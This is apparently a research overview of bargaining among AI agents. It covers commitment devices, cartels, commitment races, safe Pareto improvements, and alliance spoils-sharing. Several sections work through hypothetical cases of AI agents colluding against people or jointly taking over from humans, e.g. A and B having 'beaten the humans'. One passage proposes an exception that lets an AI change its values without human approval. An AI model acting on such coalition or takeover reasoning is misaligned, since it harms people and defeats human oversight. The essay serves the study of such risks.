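AI agents might be able to prove what humans can only assert. A strong B could let A inspect its systems, and A would then offer B at least 0.5. In many situations, the possibility of proof is enough to reveal all private information, because others take silence as a bad sign.

But an inspection can reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of two countries on the verge of war. One country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack. The first country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and when it is strong, the countries fight.

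DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution extends the conditional commitments of Kalai and colleagues to cases where agents have private information. If every agent submits the agreed commitment device, the devices reveal their agents' private information to one another and carry out the deal agreed for that information. If one agent submits a different device, the other devices withhold their agents' information from it and punish that agent.

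In the example above, A and B could avoid fighting by agreeing that B gets 0.15 if it is weak and 0.55 if it is strong, and that A will not use anything else it learns. A would then expect 0.73 instead of 0.72, and B would get 0.05 more than before in either case.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any feasible payoffs that give every agent, whatever its secret, at least what it could secure while the others punish it without revealing their own secrets. These payoffs include efficient outcomes that are impossible in Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting. But the result is another folk theorem, so A and B could equally agree on 0.2 and 0.6 for B, or on many other schedules.

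Devices that require an exact match would fail if two developers wrote slightly different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that simulates the other agents' programs and cooperates if they would disclose their private information and cooperate too. To stop the programs from simulating each other forever, each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. An agent that cheats can exploit this, but if the probability is 1%, it gains at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

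DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as an ideal that the AI systems of the time could not meet. An agent would have to prove that the code it shows governs its behaviour, which is difficult if its commitments are encoded in the weights of a neural network. Showing the code could also reveal the secrets it is meant to protect. They suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to take out any information that another agent had refused to disclose. Agents from different developers might still be unable to verify each other's devices.

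An agent's code may also reveal little about its outside resources, such as a stolen password or a hidden ally. Even complete openness would remove only the delays caused by private information. In Fearon's basic model, A and B know everything about each other's payoffs and can still spend 50 periods in a standoff.

### How cartels share profits and fall apart

Cartels, groups of firms that agree to fix prices or divide up a market, are probably the best-documented human counterpart to AI agents that collude against people. The members gain at their customers' expense, have to decide who gets how much, and usually cannot ask a court to enforce the deal. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews the research on how long cartels last and why they end.

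The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the study. Many broke up within a year, but others survived for decades. The review also covers case studies of 19 industries with 50 periods of collusion, which had a median length of six years. The causes of breakdown in these case studies were as follows.

| Cause | Share of periods of collusion that it ended |
|---|---|
| Entry by outside firms | just over a third |
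| Bargaining problems | about a quarter |
| World wars | 15% |
| Legal action | just over 10% |
| Cheating | under 10% |

Almost every cartel in the case studies had bargaining problems, so most disputes over terms did not end the collusion. Some caused temporary price wars, as in the bromine and tea industries. Larger statistical studies attribute 24% to 59% of breakdowns to cheating or disagreement, without separating the two.

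Cheating was probably rare because firms that could not prevent it seldom built lasting cartels. Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels invested heavily in monitoring. New competitors were a bigger threat because high prices attract firms outside the cartel. For colluding AI agents, the closest equivalent to a new competitor might be another AI that offers to help people on better terms.

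Many cartels agreed on a rule for sharing so that they did not have to argue over every sale:

- American makers of electrical switchgear took turns to win contracts in the 1950s. A formula known as "phases of the moon" named a new winner every two weeks.
- In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less the following year.
- Property investors in Washington, D.C. let one member win the public auction cheaply, then held a second auction among themselves and compensated the losers.
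- In Japanese construction, winning bidders paid "cooperation money" to the losers.

Such rules were harder to apply when the prizes were large and rare. A single order could amount to a year's sales for a maker of turbine generators, so these firms had to keep negotiating with each other instead. AI agents dividing the proceeds of a single takeover would be in a similar position, unless they could split the proceeds into small shares or take turns using them.

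Cartels also learned from failure. Swedish breweries negotiated for about a decade, largely without success, before they formed a cartel in 1894. A better-organised one that began in 1906 lasted 50 years. Levenstein and Suslow report that more experienced cartels generally lasted longer.

These figures probably understate how often disputes over shares prevent collusion altogether, because cartels that never got started leave few records and researchers prefer to study successful ones. One recorded failure is a 1990 attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, which collapsed within a year because a major producer refused to cooperate.

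High interest rates make future profits worth less today, so they should make firms less patient. Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found in *Price-Fixing Hits Home* that these cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. In their earlier study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), market interest rates made little difference, but cartels were more likely to break up if their members were in financial trouble. Both results support the idea that patience helps to hold an existing deal together. Neither study tested whether patient firms take longer to reach a deal, as Fearon's model predicts.

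## How incompatible commitments cause conflict, and what can limit the loss

A and B can end up with nothing if each commits to a share before knowing the other's commitment, even if they have no secrets and can enforce any deal they reach.

The simplest case is the Nash demand game. Two agents each name a share of the gain at the same moment. If the shares add up to 100% or less, each agent gets what it named, and otherwise both get nothing. (The card players who had to divide £10 without talking were playing a version of this game.)

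Say A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will demand 40% and a 30% chance that B will demand 60%. If A demands 40%, it gets 40% for certain. If A demands 60%, it has a 70% chance of getting 60% and otherwise gets nothing, which averages 42%. So A should demand 60%. If B has the same beliefs about A, it demands 60% too, and both get nothing.

Neither agent has to be foolish for this to happen. Each knew there was a 30% risk of a clash and judged it worth taking. DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a conflict that leaves everyone much worse off can still have been worth risking beforehand.

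Agents are more cautious when they would lose more in a clash. If each agent also lost the equivalent of 10% of the gain in a clash, demanding 60% would average only 39%, and both would settle for 40%. But an agent that is sure enough the other will demand 40% would risk almost any loss. Even if a clash made each agent lose as much as the whole gain, demanding 60% would be the better bet for an agent more than 87.5% sure.

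The clash is final only because neither agent can back down. In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta lets agents with incompatible demands accept the other's offer if they take a penalty, whose size neither knows when making its demand. If the penalty is the same for both, they always reach agreement in equilibrium. However, an agent may want to remove its own ability to back down.

### The race to commit first

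If A can lock in a demand for 80% and prove it before B chooses, B's best reply is to take 20%. The same thing happens in Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws away the steering wheel first and the other sees it, the other's best reply is to swerve.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could lead AI agents to commit as early as possible. Committing early here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, whether by observing it or by predicting it. An agent that thinks hard about what others will do may therefore discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate. All the agents would do better if everyone thought first, but each has a reason to commit before it has thought much.

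Two agents may then commit without knowing about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies, but one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the limit. When they meet years later, they go to war. In the earlier example where B had diminishing returns, A got 66.7% of the gain under the Nash solution and 61.8% under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If A had committed to the first and B to the second, they would be fighting over about 5% of the gain.

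People seldom ruin themselves by making incompatible commitments, which is some reason to doubt that AIs would. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, could prove that it had done so more easily than a person could, and might have less reason to fear retaliation, though he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent defend itself by not simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and now offers the proposal only as a way to stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. An agent that uses this defence is hard to coerce, but if both agents use it, each must choose its demand without knowing the other's, as in the demand game.

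### Why reading each other's code is not enough

Agents that can read each other's programs can enforce almost any deal, as Tennenholtz showed, though they might still clash. B could avoid a clash by reading A's program and demanding only what A leaves, but *Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why B might choose not to.

A can foresee that an agent that looks first is probably planning to adapt, so A has a reason to write a program that demands more from agents that look. If B expects such a program to demand 80%, looking gets B 20%. If B instead commits to 50% without looking, it does better on average as long as there is more than a 40% chance that A's program will settle for the other half.

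B could also write a program that starts with a high demand and lowers it if the two programs' demands are incompatible. This has the same problem, because A can write a program that demands more from any program that would lower its demand.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant's employer and 1 to the other's, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. Failing to meet is worth 0 to both. Each assistant submits a program that can read the other's. Suppose each thinks the other has probably submitted a program that holds out for its own favourite slot but gives way to any program that always holds out. The best reply is then a program that always holds out. Both assistants submit one, and even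 though the programs can read each other, the meeting never happens because neither is written to give way.

Agents that reason alike might avoid this conflict. If each took its own choice as strong evidence of the other's, both might choose a moderate demand. DiGiovanni thinks this could work within clusters of very similar agents but doubts that all capable agents would belong to one cluster. Two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still model the situation differently or notice different evidence.

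None of this makes a clash inevitable. The argument is that the ability to make conditional commitments does not by itself guarantee compatible demands.

### Which causes of conflict greater capability removes

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) lists the possible causes of conflict among highly capable AIs that maximise expected utility. The list builds on Fearon's and, according to Clifton, omits only a few implausible cases.

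| Cause | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A makes a demand that only a weak opponent would accept, and B turns out to be strong | Ways to prove one's strength without revealing a weak point |
| Inability to commit | A attacks now because B is growing stronger and cannot promise restraint | Verifiable commitments or a merged successor |
| Miscoordination | A and B lock in incompatible demands | Nothing known removes it entirely |
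| Conflict-prone preferences | A values harm to B for its own sake | Different preferences |

The case for the list starts from Kalai and colleagues' result that agents always have an efficient equilibrium available if they know each other's payoffs, can make conditional commitments and can hold lotteries. Lotteries matter when the prize can't be divided, as with a holy site that two countries claim. If every equilibrium is inefficient, the agents must lack at least one of these conditions. If an efficient equilibrium exists and the agents still miss it, they have either settled on a worse one or failed to coordinate.

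Conflict can also occur in *unobserved offers bargaining*, a model in which the responder sees each offer only through a noisy signal. None of Fearon's explanations seems to apply to this case. Conflict becomes less likely as the signal gets clearer and disappears when the responder sees the offer perfectly, so AI agents with good communication could probably avoid this kind of conflict.

Conflict-prone preferences make the other causes worse by shrinking the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war for the whole gain, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of that gain by fighting. Both then prefer any split from 40/60 to 60/40. If each also counts every unit the other gets as half a unit lost to itself, the range narrows to about 47/53 to 53/47. Clifton suggests that training could make agents spiteful in this way if developers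 select them for how well they score relative to their opponents, since lowering an opponent's score then helps an agent as much as raising its own.

Greater capability helps most with the first two causes. AIs could let others inspect copies of them, or build a successor bound to carry out a treaty. But they might become able to start a destructive war well before they can do either. An AI in a close contest may also lack the time to redesign itself to be transparent, and a very complex system's behaviour in a war may be too hard to summarise for anyone else.

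Partial progress can make things worse. Agents may make more threats if their threats become more credible, and better commitment tools also make it easier to lock in incompatible demands.

### A model that does not assume equilibrium

DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes how two agents with these abilities might bargain. The model has two phases.

In the pre-bargaining phase, each agent decides how to constrain the program that will later bargain for it. It can add constraints gradually, leaving other choices open until it knows more. For example, it might commit never to accept less than 50%, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained on a particular theory of rational choice. It can also spend time thinking or developing better ways to commit.

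Each agent also controls what it learns. Suppose A wants to adopt a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that it has done so. If B knows that A is watching, B has a reason to commit to a high demand immediately. A can remove that reason by visibly blocking itself from learning of B's commitments. But B may do the same, and then neither knows what the other is doing.

Bargaining begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. Each program outputs a demand and a fallback, which is what the agent will do if the demands are incompatible. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each agent carries out its fallback, which could mean leaving the resource alone or starting a fight. For example, a program could demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise demand at least half, with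 fighting as its fallback.

DiGiovanni assumes that there are only two agents, that their commitments are fully credible and that they have no private information. But these agents, unlike those in Fearon's war of attrition, need not play an equilibrium.

When both agents demand 60%, for example, they are in what DiGiovanni and colleagues call a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its own beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent would do better by switching to 40%.

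*Taboo “equilibrium”* considers reasons to expect accurate beliefs anyway. Agents could study each other's past behaviour, and some theorems show that rational learning leads to equilibrium. But B's past decisions may have involved much lower stakes, and B will have revised its views of other agents since, so A cannot be sure what to infer from those decisions. An agent that learns enough to make equilibrium a sensible prediction may also end up in a worse equilibrium than if it had committed blindly. And people often depart from equilibrium even in much simpler games. DiGiovanni therefore proposes asking which beliefs AI bargainers would plausibly have, and what each would choose given those beliefs.

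This seems reasonable for a single high-stakes encounter, but without the assumption that agents play an equilibrium, DiGiovanni's model predicts neither the shares nor how often agents would clash. Rubinstein's model and that of Abreu and Pearce give definite shares because their agents play an equilibrium.

### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

Agents can try to make clashes rarer or less harmful. One approach concerns how an agent responds to demands that seem unfair. Always giving in invites such demands, but an agent that never gives in loses all the gains from cooperating whenever it meets another that sincerely disagrees about what is fair.

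Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests that an agent accept an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than it would under the deal the agent considers fair. In the example, two agents get 12 each if they cooperate throughout and 8 each if they never do. A thinks that 12 each is fair, while B thinks that A should get 11 and B 13. A can safely accept a deal that gives A 10 and B 11. Both get more than 8, but B gets less than the 12 that A considers fair, so B gains nothing from its different view of fairness.

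In a later version, Yudkowsky has the agent accept an unfair offer with some probability. Suppose B considers an even split fair, and A demands 60%. B accepts with a probability of just under 5/6. A can then expect slightly less than 60% × 5/6 = 50%, so it would have done better to ask for half. B can expect about 33%, compared with nothing if it always refused.

| A's demand | B accepts just under this often if a clash leaves both with nothing | B accepts just under this often if a clash costs each agent as much as the whole gain |
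|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 94% |
| 70% | 71% | 88% |
| 80% | 62% | 83% |
| 90% | 56% | 79% |

The last column is higher because even a small risk of a terrible clash makes a greedy demand unprofitable, so B can give in more often when a clash would be worse.

The rule still needs a standard of fairness, and Yudkowsky assumes that each agent has one. If A sincerely believes it deserves 60%, one negotiation in six fails. The rule also deters A only if A can predict how B will respond. Once A has irrevocably committed to 60%, B would do better to accept with certainty, so the rule works only if B can resist doing so.

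In a reply to Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each agent the share that the *other* considers fair for it. If both think they deserve 60%, each gets 40% and they waste only the remaining 20%. But under this scheme, an agent's view of fairness affects only the other's share, so it could adopt a harsher view without reducing its own share. Other commenters noted that it could use this as a threat.

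### Keeping the demands but changing the conflict

Another approach changes what happens if demands clash, without changing the demands themselves. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none worse off, and some better off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for people who send representatives to negotiate. They asked whether these people could change their representatives' instructions so that everyone was sure to do at least as well as before, without guessing how the representatives would play.

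DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes three kinds of SPI for AI agents.

With **simulated conflict**, the agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour its result. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war for the whole gain, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A real war is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, while a simulated one is worth 0.6 and 0.4. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

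A **surrogate goal** is an extra goal that an agent gives its successor to serve as a harmless target for threats. Suppose B might threaten to destroy some of A's data centres unless A pays, and carrying out the threat would lower B's payoff by 3 units. A builds a successor that dislikes a certain simulation of clouds just as much as losing the data centres, and running the simulation would lower B's payoff by only 2.9. B now prefers to threaten to run the simulation. A's successor is exactly as likely to pay as before, so B has no reason to ask for more or less. If the successor refuses and B carries out the threat, A loses nothing that it originally cared about, and B loses 0.1 less than it would have by destroying the data centres.

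**Renegotiation programs.** A and B are negotiating over the values of a joint successor. In their original programs, A demands 50% of the successor's values, while B demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off.

Each agent can instead wrap its original program in a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. Check whether the other agent's program is also a renegotiation program. If not, act exactly as the original program would.
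2. If it is, make the same demand as the original program.
3. If the demands clash, propose that both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices.
4. If the other program proposes the same thing, do that. Otherwise, carry on with the original plan.

A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, but when they clash, they fight without the device. Both prefer this to what would have happened otherwise, though it might not be much better for anyone caught up in the takeover attempts.

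These devices all leave open who should get what. This is much of their appeal, because agents can benefit without first agreeing on a fair division, but it also means the original dispute remains. In the last example, A and B still fail to agree on the successor's values and still fight over them.

Some SPIs need less transparency. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens. For instance, agents could promise not to use certain weapons. Or they could promise to take a particular real action for each possible result of a "token game", then play that game by merely announcing moves. The paper also shows that working out whether a suitable SPI exists can be computationally hard.

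### How much loss agents can be sure to avoid

An SPI helps only if agents choose to use it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, an agent can always wrap its program in some renegotiation program without expecting to do worse. If the other agent will not renegotiate, or proposes something different, the wrapped program behaves like the original. If the proposals match, the outcome is at least as good for both. The main assumption is that others do not punish an agent merely for being willing to renegotiate.

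But the agents may propose different improvements, which leaves them in the original conflict. After the clash between 50% and 80%, A might propose tossing a fair coin for control of the successor, while B proposes a lottery that it would win 80% of the time. The agents then face the same bargaining problem again, this time over which improvement to adopt, and Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

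DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program offer a whole set of outcomes. Macé and colleagues (2024) explain the idea in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that claim the same territory. The territory is worth 100, and the countries can split it in any way. A war would leave each with −50.

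If their demands clash, Aliceland's program offers to accept any outcome in which Bobbesia gets 0 and Aliceland gets anything from 0 to 100. Bobbesia's program makes the same offer with the countries swapped. The only outcome in both sets is 0 for each, which they could reach by leaving the territory empty. Neither country ends up worse off than if it had conceded the whole territory, which would also have left it with 0.

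The sets can also contain better outcomes, and if they have several outcomes in common, the programs use a shared rule to pick an efficient one. Each program can read the other's code before deciding which outcomes to include in its set. Otherwise, a fallback that helps against a stubborn opponent could displace a better deal with a more generous opponent.

Aliceland risks little by making this offer, because Bobbesia gets no more from it than from giving in completely. If Aliceland also offered outcomes that gave Bobbesia 20, Bobbesia would have a reason to refuse anything less. This is why the guarantee is no larger. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, for some beliefs, agents would have no incentive to offer more.

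The general guarantee is that each agent gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. How much this helps depends on how much the agents would have lost in a conflict.

| Game | Each agent's payoff after a clash | Each agent's guaranteed payoff | Most that the two agents could have had in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War over the territory | −50 | 0 | 100 |
| Arranging a meeting | 0 | 1 | 4 |
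| Demand game at the start of this section | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the war over the territory, the guarantee halves the combined loss, from 200 to 100. In the demand game, it doesn't help, because the agents already get as much from a clash as they would by conceding fully. So the guarantee can prevent much of the destruction in a fight, but agents may still fail to agree and lose all the gains from cooperating.

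The proof also assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, read each other's programs exactly and submit their programs independently. The most doubtful assumption is that B will not become more aggressive when A adds the fallback to its set. In an update, one of the researchers accepts Lukas Finnveden's objection that the original argument for this assumption is "pretty questionable". If A offers the fallback unconditionally, B has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The proposed fix is for A to withhold the fallback from agents that do so. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda still lists this fix as something to confirm.

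### When a cheaper conflict leads to higher demands

An SPI leaves no agent worse off if the agents' strategies stay fixed, but they might choose different strategies because they expect to use it. Suppose two agents are dividing a gain of 100, and each gets −50 if their demands total more than 100. Each thinks there is a 75% chance that the other will demand 40 and a 25% chance that it will demand 60. Demanding 60 is then worth 0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 50 = 32.5 on average, which is less than the 40 an agent can get by demanding 40, so both demand 40. If an SPI raises the payoff from a clash to 0, demanding 60 is worth 45, so both demand 60 and get 0 instead of the 40 they would have received without the SPI.

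An agent should therefore agree to an SPI only if agreeing won't lead the other agent to demand more. DiGiovanni's agenda discusses two precise versions of this condition. Participation independence means that A demands the same as it would if B had not taken part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence means that A demands the same as it would if it had known in advance that B would not take part. For example, A meets the first condition but not the second if it demands 60% whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that B would refuse. Researchers have not settled whether agents would need to meet the second condition.

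Surrogate goals may avoid the problem if agents adopt them early enough. A successor that really dislikes the cloud simulation when it sets its demands would suffer if the threats were carried out, so it has no reason to inflate those demands. If A sets its demands before adopting the surrogate goal, it does have a reason to inflate them, because it knows that the threats won't hurt the agent it is now.

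The Center on Long-Term Risk, which produced much of this work, has a 2026 post on its *Research* page about why agents might opt out of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Besides higher demands and the selection problem, the post lists signalling aggressiveness as a possible reason.

### Locking out the remedy

Agents could also lose the chance to use an SPI before they understand why they might want one. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment. If the commitments don't provide for renegotiation, it is then too late to add that provision.

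Even a sensible safety rule could have this effect. Developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely, partly because AIs that are good at other tasks may still not reason carefully about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. The agenda, published in April 2026, reports that models at the time were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given substantial background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives that would still allow an SPI.

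## Alliances that must share the spoils after victory

Cartel members share profits as they earn them, but agents planning a takeover would have to win before they could divide the gains. If they expect to quarrel over the gains, they have less reason to contribute much to the takeover.

### Free-riding and the fight to come

*Brothers in Arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) studies two allies, A and B, who compete against an opponent, C, for a prize worth V. Everyone spends resources to win and loses them whatever the result. A side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so if the allies spend 20 and C spends 40, the allies win one time in three.

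Suppose first that A and B have a reliable agreement to split the prize equally. Call their combined spending X and C's spending c. An extra unit from either ally raises the allies' chance of winning by c/(X + c)², and an extra unit from C raises C's chance by X/(X + c)². In equilibrium, each of them spends up to the point where the last unit only just pays for itself. Victory is worth V/2 to an ally and V to C, so

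(V/2) × c/(X + c)² = 1 and V × X/(X + c)² = 1

It follows that c = 2X. The allies together spend V/9, C spends 2V/9, and the allies win one time in three.

If A and B have no such agreement and will fight over the prize in a second contest of the same kind, each would spend V/4 on that contest and win it half the time. Beating C is therefore worth only V/2 − V/4 = V/4 to each of them. The same calculation gives c = 4X, so the allies together spend V/25 against C's 4V/25 and win one time in five. Their combined expected payoff falls from 22% of the prize to 6%, while C's rises from 44% to 64%.

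Even with the equal split, the allies do badly because they free-ride on each other. Each bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only half the benefit, so each would rather the other made the effort. If they chose their effort as a single agent would, they would match C and win half the time. The table gives the allies' chance of winning in all four cases.

| | They will split the prize equally | They will fight over the prize |
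|---|---|---|
| **Allies choose their spending jointly** | 50% | 33% |
| **Each ally chooses its own** | 33% | 20% |

Free-riding and the coming fight over the spoils do equal damage here, and AI agents might be able to avoid either one without avoiding the other. For example, two AIs that can monitor each other's contributions could stop free-riding but still have no way to guarantee how the spoils will be divided.

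An unequal deal can also reduce free-riding. If A is sure to get 70% of the prize and B 30%, A has more reason to spend and B spends nothing. The allies then win 41% of the time, and both do slightly better than with an equal split. B ends up better off than A because only A spends. So an unequal deal can make an alliance stronger, provided that B will accept 30% after the victory.

The model leaves out the main reason A and B might need each other, which is that neither could win alone. It simply adds their spending together. If all three fought separately, each would expect V/9, the same as an ally gets from an equal split, so the allies gain nothing by joining forces. The model also treats C as a single decision-maker, but humans have free-riders and quarrels of their own, which would narrow C's advantage.

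### What people did in the laboratory

In the published experiment, Ke and colleagues found that former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. The allies expected this, and put less effort into beating their opponent than allies who knew they would share the prize equally. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), even when allies were guaranteed an equal split, their combined effort was only half that of the lone player, as the theory predicts.

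An earlier version of the study came to a different conclusion. In Ke and colleagues' 2010 working paper, 240 students in Munich played 12 rounds each, in one of four treatments:

- **Share:** the allies split a prize of 450 equally.
- **Share900:** the same, with a prize of 900.
- **Fight:** the allies fought over the prize of 450 after winning it.
- **FightNH:** two strangers fought over 450, with no earlier contest.

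In the second half of the Share treatment, each ally spent about 16% of the prize and the lone player about 31%, so the two sides had nearly equal chances of winning. Allies in the Fight treatment together spent about as much against the opponent as those in Share, although in theory they should have spent only about a third as much. When they then fought each other for the prize, they spent a combined 76% of it, compared with 80% for strangers and a predicted 50%.

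Konrad, Ke and Morath's 2012 conference version already had the results of the published paper, which reversed those of an earlier version. The published result is the one to use, but the reversal is a reason not to put much weight on the size of the effect. Fighting side by side did not make people gentler with each other afterwards in either the earlier or the published version.

In these treatments, allies had no choice about whether to fight. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2015), they could choose. After a victory, each ally voted to split the prize or fight over it, and if even one voted to fight, a fight followed nine times in ten. The 2013 working paper by Ke and colleagues reports that 282 participants each played 24 rounds in one of four treatments. In the base treatment, the peaceful split was equal. In another, it was 70/30, and a random draw after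 the victory decided who would get more. In the last two, the split was equal, but the allies had to declare in advance whether they intended to share peacefully, either in private or to the other players, depending on the treatment.

| Treatment | Allies who voted to fight | Victories that ended in a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| 70/30 split | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal split, private declaration | 16.8% | 27.5% |
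| Equal split, public declaration | 14.4% | 25.4% |

None of these fights made sense for someone who cared only about money. The prize was 450, so a player offered 30% could have had 135 for certain. The expected payoff from fighting was 112.5 if both players spent the equilibrium amount, but they spent about 165 each on average, which reduced it to about 60. Players offered 30% were still about 31 percentage points more likely to vote for a fight than those offered 70%. Ke and colleagues suggest that people may care about how they do compared with the other player, as well as what they get.

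The allies seem to have anticipated the trouble. Each spent about 17 less on beating the opponent with the 70/30 split than in the base treatment, where each spent about 54. The inequality could not reduce free-riding here, because nobody knew during the first contest who would get the larger share.

Promises to share did little to prevent fights between allies. In public, 89% of allies declared that they would share, compared with 81% in private, but about as many victories ended in a fight. Among the players who broke a public declaration, 69% had promised to share and then voted to fight. But publicly declaring an intention to fight led the other ally to spend about 31 less against the common opponent.

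Players were also more likely to vote for a fight the more they had spent relative to their ally, by about one percentage point for every 10 tokens of difference. They may have felt entitled to more or wanted to punish a free-rider, which makes this another dispute over what to equalise.

How far these results apply to AI depends on why people fought. An agent that cared only about its own resources would have taken the 135, but one trained to outscore rivals might not have. The allies in both experiments also had no choice about joining, and Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that this matters. Weakly motivated players had a reason to join an alliance and free-ride, while strongly motivated ones preferred to stand alone, but players also put some extra effort into alliances they had chosen to form.

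### Deals that victory undoes

Even an ally that cares only about its own resources will reject a share worth less to it than a fight. In the contest above, A and B would each reject less than 25% because they were equally strong. If victory makes one of them much stronger, a deal they could both accept beforehand may no longer hold.

The history of wartime alliances gives some reason to worry about this. Ke and colleagues' 2010 paper quotes the historian Robert Bunselmeyer, who wrote that Britain and France cooperated on economic matters for most of the First World War but became the main competitors for German reparations once victory was certain. Allies also plan for this competition in advance. In January 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, instructions for American officers preparing to confer with the British warned: "Never absent from British minds are their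 postwar interests, commercial and military."

The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause many bargaining failures, which is the commitment problem on Fearon's list of reasons for war. For example, suppose A and B have beaten the humans and now hold resources that yield 1 per period. If they fight, 20% of the yield is lost for good and the winner takes the rest. Today each would win half the time. From the next period on, A would win 90% of the time, because the chip factories are on its side and B's main contribution, access to a human system, no longer has any value.

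Once A is stronger, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per period from a fight, so it will not settle for less, and B can get at most 0.28. If B fights today, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per period, which has a present value of 4 at a discount factor of 0.9. The best peaceful offer A can credibly make is everything today and 0.28 per period afterwards, which is worth 1 + 2.52 = 3.52, so B attacks now.

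Both would be better off with an even split forever, which is worth 5 to each. A would promise that today but would have no reason to keep the promise tomorrow. The threat of punishment would not make A keep it, because the worst B can do is fight, and A would rather fight than accept half.

Patience makes this problem worse. At a discount factor of 0.8, fighting is worth 2 to B and A's best offer is worth 2.12, so they can stay at peace. Above about 0.83, B cares so much about being weak later that no payment today can make up for it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, patience made deals easier to keep because the agents' strength stayed the same.

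*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested this in the laboratory. Participants were paid according to their choices and repeatedly divided resources while their bargaining strength changed. Outcomes were more wasteful when further rounds were more likely, as the model predicted. An experiment by McBride and Skaperdas (2009), which Ke and colleagues describe, had a similar result. In it, a fight could eliminate one of the two players, so the other would not have to fight again. Players fought more often when the future mattered more.

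The speed of the shift is as important as its size. At a discount factor of 0.9, B prefers to attack only if A's chance of winning would otherwise jump from 50% to more than 83% in a single period. If the same rise took many periods, A could compensate B at each step. A takeover could shift power very suddenly, since control of factories, data centres and weapons would change hands all at once.

B might still join the alliance. If victory made A stronger immediately, B should ignore any promise of half and expect between 0.08 and 0.28 per period, where 0.08 is its own value from a fight. That could still be more than it gets under human control. B might ask for some of the assets before the takeover, or insist that it end up with the chip factories. A verifiable commitment or a merged successor would remove the problem, if the agents could build one in time.

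### Which alliances hold together

With three parties, an agent also has to consider who would be removed next. *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) studies societies in which no institution can make political promises binding. In the simplest version, any group with more than half of the members' total power can remove everyone else, and those who remain share the resources in proportion to their power.

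Each member of a winning alliance would like to share the spoils with as few others as possible. But removing one member changes the balance of power among the rest, so a member that helps with the first removal may be removed next. A ruling coalition lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group within it could take over and then hold together itself.

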